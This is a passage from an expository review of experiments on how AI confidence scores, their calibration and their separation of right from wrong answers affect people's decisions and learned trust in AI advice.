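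The table breaks this condition twice. The AI's probability rises from the second row to the last, but the true chance falls from 70% to 45%. The doctor's suspicion rises from the third row to the last, but the true chance falls from 82.5% to 45%.

If the condition holds, some monotone strategy is the best possible. If it nearly holds, so that the true chance never falls by more than a small amount *α*, some monotone strategy is nearly the best. When a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the paper's bound on the loss is 2.5*α*, so violations of up to two points reduce accuracy by at most five points. The bound can be very loose. For the table's largest violation, 37.5 points, the bound gives no guarantee, yet the loss is only three points.

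Calibrating the scores separately for each level of the doctor's suspicion restores alignment. For worried doctors, the AI's 40% would become 70% and its 60% would become 45%. For the others, 40% would become 20% and 60% would become 82.5%. A doctor who diagnosed the disease whenever the score was above 50% would then be right for 71% of patients. The system has to learn the doctor's opinion before showing its score, and its developers need records of the doctors' past opinions.

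The paper also analyses data from four tasks that people did with an AI's help. People made better decisions in the tasks where the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own. The tasks could differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

### The card game

The same two researchers tested the theory directly with a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Each round had a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 of them, estimated the probability that a card drawn at random from the pile would be red, and guessed its colour. The AI then gave its own probability of red, and the player could revise the guess. A correct final guess won a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point. Players saw the drawn card after each of the 24 rounds.

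The AI's probabilities were calibrated by design. Piles came in pairs with the same AI probability, and the true share of red cards was as far above that probability in one pile as it was below it in the other.

The researchers changed the alignment by choosing which cards players saw. For one group of about 100 players, they biased the sample toward the AI's probability. Suppose that one pile has 25 red cards and another has 45, so the AI gives 54% for both. The bias makes the first pile look redder than it is and the second blacker. By a rough calculation from the game's formula, a player would typically see about 14 red cards out of 21 from the first pile and about 9 from the second. Players should guess black for the first pile and red for the second, even though they see more red cards from the first. For a second group, the researchers biased the sample away from the AI's probability,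 and for a third they didn't bias it.

On average, players were more likely to guess red when their own confidence in red or the AI's was higher, much as the theory assumes. The largest violation of the alignment condition was 20 percentage points in the first group, 10 in the second and 6 in the third.

The researchers counted how often the final guess matched the pile's majority colour. When a player's first guess was wrong, players in the two better-aligned groups corrected it more often than those in the first group, by at least 15 percentage points, and the statistical evidence for this was very strong. But in some rounds where the first guess was right, the AI misled players in the better-aligned groups.

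This difference fits the theory, but the theorem does not explain it. The researchers calculated that the best monotone strategy would have been almost equally accurate in each group, so the first group's worse performance was not due to calibrated scores limiting what a rational person could achieve.

Overlapping mistakes are a more likely reason. A player who saw 14 red cards from the mostly black pile guessed red, and the AI's 54% also pointed to red, so the AI did not contradict the mistake. When the cards were biased away from the AI's probability, a misleading sample tended to make the player and the AI disagree. The paper reports that disagreements in which the AI could help or mislead were more common in the better-aligned groups. Both the alignment and the players' cards differed between groups, so the 15-point gain partly reflects how often the AI's errors coincided with the players',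 the same overlap that limited the income experiment.

A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison with the first, because its players saw the same kinds of samples and only the AI's scores differed. The researchers used data from 302 other players to recalibrate the scores separately for four levels of player confidence. Within each level, they sorted past rounds into five bins by the AI's probability and replaced that probability with the actual share of red cards in the bin. This cut the largest violation from 20 points to 12.

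Players with the recalibrated scores ended up with the better guess about two percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence for a gain was very strong when the first guess had been right but weak when it had been wrong, where a gain was only about 2.6 times as probable as a loss. The researchers expect a larger effect from finer groups or more data. But they recalibrated using the true make-up of each pile, which gives a more reliable estimate than single draws do. A hospital or bank would usually know only how each case turned out, so it would need more records to correct its scores equally well.

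## Scores that are too high or too low

The AI in the card game was calibrated by design, but many real AIs give scores that are too high or too low on average. Li and colleagues studied the effect of such scores in two experiments, reported in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*.

### Ten points too high or too low

In the first experiment, 126 people looked at photos and chose whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw the AI's answer with a percentage score and made a final choice. The AI was a script that gave the right answer for 70% of the photos. People working alone were right on 65.1%.

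Each participant worked with one of three AIs, with 42 people assigned to each. The scores averaged 60% for the underconfident AI, 70% for the calibrated one and 80% for the overconfident one, and every score was within 15 points of its AI's average. Participants practised on ten photos, answered a survey about the AI and then judged 30 more photos. They never learned which answers were right, because the researchers wanted to imitate work where nobody can check the answer immediately.

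The survey defined the three kinds of AI and asked participants which kind they had. Of the 42 people with the underconfident AI, 12 (29%) chose correctly, as did 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one (26%), both below the third expected from guessing. Most thought their AI's scores were about right, and the three groups reported similar trust in the AI.

Their decisions differed much more:

| AI | Average score | Switch rate | Switches to a right answer | Switches to a wrong answer | Gain in accuracy |
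|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 60% | 40% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.5 points |
| Calibrated | 70% | 57% | 5.7 | 2.5 | 11.9 points |
| Overconfident | 80% | 70% | 5.6 | 3.7 | 7.2 points |

The numbers of switches are estimated averages per participant over the 30 photos. They are based on reading the paper's "disuse" rate as a share of the 21 photos the AI got right and its "misuse" rate as a share of the 9 it got wrong, which fits the other figures.

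Scores that were ten points too high or too low reduced participants' accuracy by about five points compared with calibrated scores. If each group started near 65%, the group with the calibrated AI finished at about 77% and the other two at about 72%. Even with misleading scores, people did better than they would have alone. No group saw the AI's answers without scores, so the experiment can't show whether hiding a misleading score would have been better than displaying it.

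Participants seem to have taken the scores at face value. Someone who is right 65% of the time and sees a score of 60% will keep their own answer, although the AI may be right 70% of the time.

But the switches don't quite fit this explanation. Higher scores should make people switch more often to both right and wrong answers, but the overconfident AI increased only the wrong switches. There may have been little room for more right ones, because a typical participant was wrong on only about seven of the photos that the AI got right, and people with the calibrated AI already switched on nearly six of these. Another possibility is that the three sets of scores also differed in separation. The researchers describe how they set the average and range of the scores, but not how the scores differed between right and wrong answers.

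### Warning people about the scores

In the second experiment, another 126 people did the same task with the same three AIs, but with help in judging the scores. Before the practice photos, they read a message about whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each practice photo, they learned whether they had been right, and at the end of practice they saw their own accuracy and the AI's.

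After reading a message that said which way their AI was miscalibrated, 76% of people with an underconfident AI and 74% of those with an overconfident one recognised this. These figures measure whether people remembered and believed the message more than whether they could detect miscalibration on their own.

The help did not significantly improve decisions. The table compares the two experiments, with trust in the AI's answers measured on a scale from 1 to 7.

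| AI | Trust, without help → with help | Switch rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 4.99 → 4.42 | 40% → 45% | 6.5 → 7.0 points |
| Calibrated | 5.17 → 5.01 | 57% → 59% | 11.9 → 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | 5.22 → 4.42 | 70% → 46% | 7.2 → 8.0 points |

People who learned that the scores were wrong also lost trust in the answers, even though these were as accurate as before. Those with the overconfident AI made fewer wrong switches (about 2.8 instead of 3.7) but also fewer right ones (4.1 instead of 5.6). They seem to have become suspicious of the AI in general instead of taking some points off each score, which is the sensible reaction to an overconfident AI.

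The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example described an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from a score of 80% would estimate the AI's accuracy at 60%, which is lower than their own, and would keep their own answer.

That can't explain the result for the underconfident AI. Its example also described a 20-point gap, so people should have switched much more often, but the switch rate rose by only about four points, not a significant change. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and hesitation as a lack of skill. If so, telling people that an AI is underconfident could lower their opinion of it.

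The researchers ran the two experiments one after the other with different volunteers, so comparisons between them are weaker than comparisons within each. Within the second experiment, help still did not close the gap, since people with the calibrated AI gained 12.5 points while the other two groups gained 7 and 8.

### Confident mistakes and hesitant right answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) looked at individual cases in which an AI's confidence was misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw advice from a scripted AI that was right on half the puzzles, and could then change their answer. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

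The AI described itself in words as highly, moderately or slightly confident. In eight puzzles, which the researchers called calibrated, it was highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. In seven, which they called miscalibrated, it was highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. It was moderately confident in the other five.

Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated cases (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

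The paper also reports the odds that people ended up with a wrong answer, which convert into the percentages below.

| AI's confidence | AI right, person wrong at first: person ends up right | AI wrong, person right at first: person ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 32% |
| Medium | 41% | 7% |
| Low | 14% | 12% |

People accepted correct advice more than four times as often when the AI was highly confident as when it was only slightly confident. High confidence also made them more likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. They made that switch less than half as often as they accepted correct advice, perhaps because someone who has solved a logic puzzle can check the solution.

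These reactions largely explain the difference between the two kinds of case. In calibrated cases, right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence, so people accepted 65% of the useful corrections and lost 12% of their right answers. In miscalibrated cases the confidence was reversed, and people accepted only 14% of the useful corrections and lost 32% of their right answers.

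The study has two limits as evidence about calibration. The first is that participants saw words instead of numbers. Fregosi and colleagues chose words because people interpret percentages inconsistently, and they note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence while another treated it as medium. But calibration compares a stated probability with actual accuracy, and "highly confident" isn't a specific probability. If the AI's high-confidence answers were right 70% of the time, they would be well calibrated for a reader who takes the phrase to mean 70% and overconfident for one who takes it to mean 95%.

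The other limit is that the researchers applied the word "calibrated" to single answers, although calibration is a property of groups of answers. A perfectly calibrated AI gets one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence wrong, and their definition would count each of those mistakes as miscalibration. The definition actually captures separation, or how well the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers themselves equate miscalibrated scores with poor metacognitive sensitivity, and "metacognitive sensitivity" is the psychologists' term for separation.

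The AI's confidence did very little to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. Of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, eight had high confidence in a correct answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and the other seven had the reverse. Every participant worked with this one AI, so the 20-point and 2-point gains come from two kinds of case with the same AI. People might rely on the confidence even more if it were usually a good guide.

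The puzzles also differed between the two kinds of case. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so some of the difference in gains could be due to the puzzles themselves. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend a random order in future studies.

After each puzzle, participants rated the usefulness of the AI's advice from 1 to 4. The average was 2.21 for calibrated cases and 2.09 for miscalibrated ones. The researchers take this small difference as a sign that people sensed when the confidence was misleading. Ratings varied much more with the AI's confidence, averaging 2.48 when it was high and 1.87 when it was low.

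### Calibration and people's actions

Nizri and colleagues changed an AI's actual calibration. They trained neural networks to predict rain in Australia and loan repayment, then corrected the scores using isotonic regression. This method replaces each score with the share of past cases at about that score that turned out positive. It never gives a higher old score a lower new one, so it hardly changes separation. The correction cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, and left the networks' accuracy at about 80%.

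In the rain experiment, participants saw the probability of rain on the day of a hypothetical outdoor activity and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the loan experiment, they rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could then change their rating. They gained or lost up to 10 cents on each loan, depending on the outcome. Each person went through 20 cases, learned the outcome of each and rated their trust in the system. Thirty people used each version of the rain system, and 35 used each version of the loan system.

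Calibration made no significant difference to trust. To measure the effect of calibration on actions, the researchers calculated the correlation between the probabilities each participant saw and the ratings they gave. The correlation was slightly higher with the calibrated rain system than with the uncalibrated one, but slightly lower with the calibrated loan system than with its uncalibrated version. The researchers conclude that calibration alone does not necessarily bring people's decisions closer to the predictions.

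This measure would miss an effect like the one in the city experiment. A correlation measures how closely ratings rise and fall with the probabilities, not how high the ratings are overall. If a correction lowered every rain probability by ten points and people lowered each of their ratings by half a point, they would cancel fewer activities, but the correlation would be exactly the same. The result is therefore compatible with people taking whatever number they see at face value. The study also did not measure whether calibration led to better decisions about the weather, because participants never said what chance of rain would make cancelling worthwhile.

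Some researchers have distorted scores on purpose to help users. Nizri and colleagues pushed calibrated probabilities toward the extremes, which people tend to discount, and found that people's actions then followed the predictions more closely.

### When a less accurate AI helps more

The city experiment changed the level of the scores, and the puzzle experiment mostly concerned separation. Li and Steyvers varied separation directly in an experiment with 110 people. Participants watched three-second animations of moving dots in four colours and decided which colour had the most dots. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence score and could change their own answer. After each of the 100 animations, they learned the right answer.

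Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs. Four were right on 66% of the animations but differed in separation, with AUCs from 0.5 (uninformative) to 0.99 (nearly perfect). The fifth was right on only 55%, about as often as the participants, but had an AUC of 0.99.

People with the 55% AI reached 78% accuracy. Those whose AI was right 66% of the time but had uninformative scores reached 67%.

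Out of 100 animations, the less accurate AI is right on 55 and wrong on 45. If it gave high scores to all the right answers and low scores to all the wrong ones, a person could accept the 55 and answer the other 45 alone. The participants with this AI were right 57% of the time on their own, so at that rate they would get about 26 of those 45, for a total of 81. The more accurate AI's scores are uninformative, so people can't tell which 34 of its answers are wrong, and their best simple strategy is to accept everything and get 66.

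The advantage depends on how well the person judges the 45 remaining animations. Someone guessing among the four colours would get a quarter of them right, or about 11, and finish with 66, no better than with the other AI.

Real scores overlap, so a person has to choose a score above which to follow the AI. Li and Steyvers call this the switch-point, the score at which the AI's chance of being right equals the person's. If the person is equally sure about every case, joint accuracy is

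$$\text{joint accuracy} = a\,[1-\Phi(r)] + h\,[a\,\Phi(r) + (1-a)\,\Phi(r+d)]$$

$$r = \frac{\text{logit}(h)-\text{logit}(a)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Separation, *d*, is the distance in standard deviations between the average logit scores of right and wrong answers. AUCs of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99 correspond to *d* values of about 1.0, 1.7 and 3.3.

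Φ(*r*) is the share of the AI's right answers that score below the switch-point, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of its wrong answers that score below it. For the AI that is right 55% of the time and a person who is right 57% of the time, these shares are 5% and 95%. Out of 100 animations, the person accepts 52 of the AI's 55 right answers and rejects 43 of its 45 wrong ones. The person then answers 46 animations alone and gets 26 right, for a total of 78 right answers.

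The table sets the formula's predictions, calculated from each group's unaided accuracy, beside the results.

| AI's accuracy | AUC | People alone | Formula | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People in every group came close to the formula, although it assumes they know exactly how reliable each score is. The 55% AI also helped significantly more than the 66% AIs with AUCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89.

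The average level of the scores does not appear in the formula. If an AI raises all its scores, a person who knows this can raise the switch-point to match and lose nothing. Someone who is right 65% of the time should follow a calibrated AI when its score is above 65%. If the AI's scores are always ten points too high, they should follow it when its score is above 75%. The participants in the city experiment apparently didn't make this adjustment, which would explain why miscalibration reduced their accuracy. They got no feedback during the main task, while the participants in the dot experiment saw the right answer every time. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tests whether practice with feedback lets people recover from miscalibrated scores.

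The dot experiment was favourable to separation in other ways. All the animations had the same numbers of dots, so the AI's mistakes probably didn't fall on animations that people also found hard. An AUC of 0.99 is also unusually high. Li and Steyvers examined 102 versions of open language models on a reading test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC. The more accurate model usually separates better too, so a developer will not often have to choose between accuracy and separation.

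Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), applied the same theory to real classifiers and to people's answers about distorted photographs. A computer paired 20 versions of five neural networks with the people and, for each image, chose the answer of whichever had been more accurate at that level of confidence. The formula predicted the pairs' accuracy well (a correlation of 0.92). Better separation helped, but apparently less than in the dot experiment. If the reported coefficient of 0.07 is in raw units, raising a classifier's AUC by 0.1 adds about 0.7 percentage points to the pair's accuracy, compared with roughly 2 points among the people watching dots.

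### Learning caution from an underconfident AI

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports some benefit from scores that were too low. The 300 novice participants estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time and gave its prediction after each of their estimates, then worked without it in the last part of the experiment.

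One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from human estimates. Another saw the same probabilities after the researchers calibrated them, which made most of them close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the AI's answers.

At the start, participants were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of their estimates were 10% or lower or 90% or higher. Only the group with the cautious AI became better calibrated. Its calibration error, the average squared gap between estimates and actual frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

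These participants' ability to tell the two kinds of cell apart did not clearly improve more than that of the other groups, so they may have learned to make less extreme estimates in general without learning which cells were hard to judge. The change resembles the drift toward an AI's confidence in *As Confidence Aligns*, but here it improved people's calibration. An AI that is right 94% of the time must report very high confidence to be calibrated, but novices who are right 70% of the time should not be that confident.

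## Learning what a score is worth over repeated trials

People who judged city photographs with an overconfident AI took its scores roughly at face value, but they never found out which answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers tested whether people can correct for misleading scores when they find out after each case whether the AI was right.

### Judging an AI from its score alone

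Each of the 200 participants saw 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, the screen showed the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants said whether the AI was right or wrong and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly. They earned one cent for each correct judgment. Every colour actually had the same number of dots, so the score was the only useful clue.

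The AI was right on half the trials, so anyone who always gave the same verdict would be correct 50% of the time. Participants did not know the AI's accuracy rate. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned them to one of four patterns of scores. The typical scores in the table are medians calculated from the researchers' score distributions, and the last two columns show how often participants correctly judged whether the AI was right.

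| Pattern | Typical score, AI right | Typical score, AI wrong | Best rule | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Even the standard pattern was calibrated only on average. Its scores averaged 50%, matching the AI's accuracy, but the distributions imply that answers shown at 60% were right about 96% of the time and answers shown at 40% only about 4% of the time. Participants in this group also had to learn what the scores meant, which helps explain why they started at 62%.

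People using the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. People who saw reversed scores started out doing worse than chance because they trusted high scores, which usually came with wrong answers. They improved by as many points as the standard group, but from a much lower start.

The reversed group's average combines learners and non-learners. Li and Steyvers counted participants as learners if they judged more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. By that test, 44% of the reversed group never learned, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The test is rough, since a person guessing at random would pass it about 13% of the time, and a person with a true accuracy of 70% would fail it about 23% of the time. On average, the non-learners stopped believing that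 a high score meant a right answer, but they ended up ignoring the score instead of learning to treat a high one as a sign of a wrong answer.

### The learning model

Li and Steyvers describe each participant with two numbers that change from trial to trial. If the AI shows a score *c*, the participant believes that the answer has a chance *v* of being right, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \cdot \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

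This is a straight line on the log-odds scale. The intercept *b* is baseline trust, and the slope *w* is sensitivity to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value. The average participant began with *b* at about 0.6 and *w* at about 0.7, and so treated a score of 50% as 65%.

After each trial, the participant compares the belief with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference is the prediction error, and it changes both numbers:

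$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,(g - v)$$

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\cdot\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates *α* determine how much one error changes a person's trust and sensitivity. Each participant has four, because trust and sensitivity can change at different speeds in the model, and right and wrong answers can have different effects. The rule is a version of one that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner devised in 1972 to explain how animals learn to associate a signal with an outcome.

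Suppose that a participant with the overconfident AI has *b* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.6 and sees a score of 70%. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, so the participant's belief in log-odds is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 1.11, or 75%. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is −0.75. In this group the fitted learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. The update is therefore

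$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.6 + 0.46 \times (-0.75) = 0.25$$

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.6 + 0.05 \times (-0.75) \times 0.85 = 0.57$$

The next time the participant sees 70%, the belief will be 0.25 + 0.57 × 0.85 = 0.73 in log-odds, or 68%, which is seven points lower than before the AI's wrong answer. This is still far too high, since answers shown at 70% in this pattern were right only about a quarter of the time. If the AI had been right, the prediction error would have been only +0.25, and the belief would have risen by about three points.

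A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the outcome of that trial can change trust but not sensitivity. Scores below 50% have negative log-odds. A wrong answer at 20% therefore increases sensitivity, because the low score was a good warning.

Over the 50 trials, baseline trust fell to −1.9 in the overconfident group and rose to 2.5 in the underconfident group. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in every group except the reversed one. These values imply that people ended up accepting answers scored above about 66% from the overconfident AI and above about 29% from the underconfident AI. Both cutoffs are close to the best rules in the table, although 66% is still a little too low.

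The model predicted 75% of participants' individual judgments. Li and Steyvers also interpret the fitted learning rates as a sign that people learn most from the most informative outcomes. For example, people with the overconfident AI changed their trust faster after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29). This interpretation is less secure for sensitivity, because the overconfident AI's wrong answers had scores clustered around 50%. At such scores, the formula barely changes the slope whatever the learning rate, so those trials provide little information about the rate.

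### Why learning will usually be harder

The experiment shows that people can learn to correct a score, but under conditions that made learning unusually easy. The AI was wrong on about 25 of the 50 trials, which gave participants many errors to learn from. An AI that is right 90% of the time would make about five errors in 50 trials.

The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. An ideal observer could have correctly judged whether the AI was right on 97% of trials, and the distributions imply an AUC of about 0.998. Shi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.73 for the stated confidence of a real language model. When the scores for right and wrong answers overlap that much, even someone who has fully learned the pattern will often see a high score on a wrong answer, and each such case may temporarily push their estimates in the wrong direction.

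The distortions were also large. A score of 73% from the overconfident AI was equivalent to 50% from the standard one. The scores for the city photographs were off by only ten points. A person would need to see about 80 answers scored at 80% to tell an AI that gets 70% of them right from a calibrated one, if the gap has to be twice the standard error.

Finally, participants had no evidence of their own, because the dots contained no answer. This isolates learning about the score but leaves out the harder part of most decisions, weighing the score against your own evidence. Participants never gave their own answer, so the study measures judgments about the AI, not reliance in the usual sense. A doctor or loan officer could check the AI against their own view of a case, which might speed up learning or, if their view is poor, mislead them.

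### One accuracy figure against many scores

Users often know something about an AI's overall record as well as its confidence score on each case. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) varied both in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*. They asked 1,224 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict, from profiles of real speed daters, whether one person would want to see the other again. The experiment used the usual answer-first procedure and showed a confidence score beside each AI prediction.

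The researchers varied three facts about the AI, each with a high and a low version:

- The stated accuracy, which participants read at the start, was 60% or 90%.
- The observed accuracy, on the first 20 profiles, was 55% or 95%. Participants learned this figure, along with their own accuracy, only after finishing all 20.
- The confidence scores were either all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%.

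Everyone then judged another 20 profiles and saw the same AI predictions, 16 of which were right. The table shows how much each fact changed people's responses on these profiles, measured as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Difference between high and low | Belief that the prediction is right | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Reported trust |
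|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

High scores made people say that a prediction was more likely to be right, but did not make them follow it more. Observed accuracy had the largest effect on what they did, and high stated accuracy increased switching mainly when observed accuracy was also high. Before participants had seen any track record, high scores had perhaps a slight effect on switching (0.15, with an interval that just includes zero).

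This seems to contradict the income experiment, in which people switched much more often when the score was above 80%, but the designs differ. Zhang and colleagues' participants saw scores from 50% to 100%, so they could treat an answer at 95% differently from one at 55%. Each of Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw only high scores or only low ones. An AI whose scores are always 85% or more gives people little reason to trust one prediction over another, and they may have got used to its scores. The experiment therefore shows that generally high confidence does little to make people follow an AI, but not whether people respond to differences between one AI's scores.

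The way the question was asked may also partly explain the rise in stated belief. Participants saw a score between 0 and 1 and then rated the prediction's chance of being right on the same scale, so they could have used the score as a starting point for their answer. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest this explanation, and they also suggest that people regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate.

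Participants probably gave the observed accuracy too much weight. An AI that is right on 11 of 20 cases could have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 32% to 77%, and an AI that is right on 19 of 20 could have a long-run accuracy as low as 75%. All the AIs were right on 80% of the second set of profiles, and participants alone were right on 63%. Participants who followed the AI less because of its poor record on the first 20 profiles probably lost accuracy.

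In the learning model, a summary such as "right on 55% of cases" can change baseline trust but gives no information about sensitivity, because it doesn't show which scores went with the errors. Sensitivity would have been hard to learn from three of the four AIs in this study anyway, because the link between their scores and their accuracy across the 40 profiles was not statistically significant.

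### When the answers come late or never

The learning rule needs an outcome for every score, and much real work doesn't provide one. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), the typical study of AI assistance doesn't provide outcome feedback either, and reported joint results tend to be better in the few that do.

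Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, randomly gave or withheld feedback. Their AI showed no confidence score, but people still had to learn how reliable it was. The 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then got advice on five of them from a language model. The researchers had instructed it to argue either for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. It always argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which students had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average. Some students had a conversation with the AI, and others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows how many adopted the wrong answer on the fifth question.

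| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people were less likely to follow the AI's last, wrong answer if its record was poor. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference, even though the AI had been either perfect or useless. In two earlier experiments, Jones and colleagues found that reliance started high and fell when people saw errors, so people who get no feedback keep their initial trust. In one of these experiments, students without feedback rated the always-wrong AI as wrong more often than the always-right one, but they followed the two equally often. They may have had suspicions too weak to act on.

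Some older studies found that people can judge an adviser without feedback, for example by comparing the adviser's answers with their own. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment in which people came to trust advisers who agreed with them confidently. In their own experiments, Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing questions on which each student was wrong half the time and having the AI disagree half the time.

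How much a person can learn from agreement depends on their own skill. In a yes-or-no task with unrelated mistakes, a person who is right with probability *h* will agree with an AI that is right with probability *a* at a rate of

$$P(\text{agree}) = ha + (1-h)(1-a)$$

Suppose that an AI is right on 90% of its high-scoring answers and 60% of its low-scoring ones. A person who is right 75% of the time will agree with 70% of the high-scoring answers and 55% of the low-scoring ones. The 30-point difference in accuracy produces a 15-point difference in agreement, which is harder to notice. Someone who is right 55% of the time sees a difference of only three points, and someone who is guessing sees none. The people who most need the AI's help are therefore least able to find out on their own whether its scores reflect its accuracy. If the person and the AI make the same mistakes, agreement will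 also make the AI look better than it is.

When feedback arrives late, people may not know which decision it refers to. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed 26 people playing a naval strategy game. Once a minute for up to seven minutes, players divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with one AI advising on each. They played six games and saw their final score after each one.

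The timing of defence affected the score most. But after a bad game, players often kept the same defence and sent out their attacking aircraft later, which made little difference. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser, but they infer the blame from what players changed, and a player might have changed the attack for other reasons, such as caution after a loss. Players could also watch the score during the game, so the feedback was not entirely delayed.

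Half of the players saw a confidence score beside each recommendation, but the analysis pools them with the other half, so it does not show whether scores made it easier to find the cause of a loss. Scores could in principle make it harder, since a player who sees 14 recommendations, each with a score, and then a single result cannot work out a prediction error for any of them.

### Weeks and years

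Participants in *Learning to Trust* completed fifty trials in about nine minutes. Most research on AI-assisted decisions is limited to a single session, as *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out, and the longer studies rarely include a confidence score for each case.

*Missing Pieces* (2024), the study closest to this question, followed gig drivers who repeatedly used an AI tool to plan their working hours. Showing some drivers their predicted earnings as a range instead of a single figure improved their trust. Drivers' trust in the tool and willingness to rely on it depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were. Hedged wording made them more willing to rely on it even when their trust was low. A range is related to a confidence score but expresses uncertainty about a quantity. The results are also more about trust and willingness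 to rely on the tool than about better decisions.

Experience may also change people's own answers. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, published in the *Journal of Management Studies*, reports six studies of credit rating, each with three sessions, in which the AI was more accurate than its users. As users gained experience, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's advice, probably because they were learning from its more accurate ratings. But people who have started to think like the AI will agree with it more often whether or not it is right, so they lose some of their ability to check it.

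A user's knowledge of an AI can also go out of date. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* describes logistics experts who had worked with one AI planning system for several years. They came to trust it despite flaws they could point out, but inconsistencies and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust. Recalibrating an AI's scores could cause a similar problem. Someone who had learned to accept an overconfident AI's answers only when they scored above 75% would reject too many good ones after its developer corrected the scores, at least until they relearned the scale.

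### From one task to the next

A person who learns how to interpret an AI's confidence scores on one kind of question may interpret them the same way on another kind, where that could be wrong. *Learning to Trust* did not test this. The best evidence on transfer comes from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), and it concerns beliefs about an AI's overall accuracy.

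The study's 240 participants used what they believed was a single AI assistant for three tasks of ten cases each, in random order. It was right on 30% of cases when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each case, participants either let the AI answer or answered themselves, and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the AI would be right on the next case. The AI showed no confidence score.

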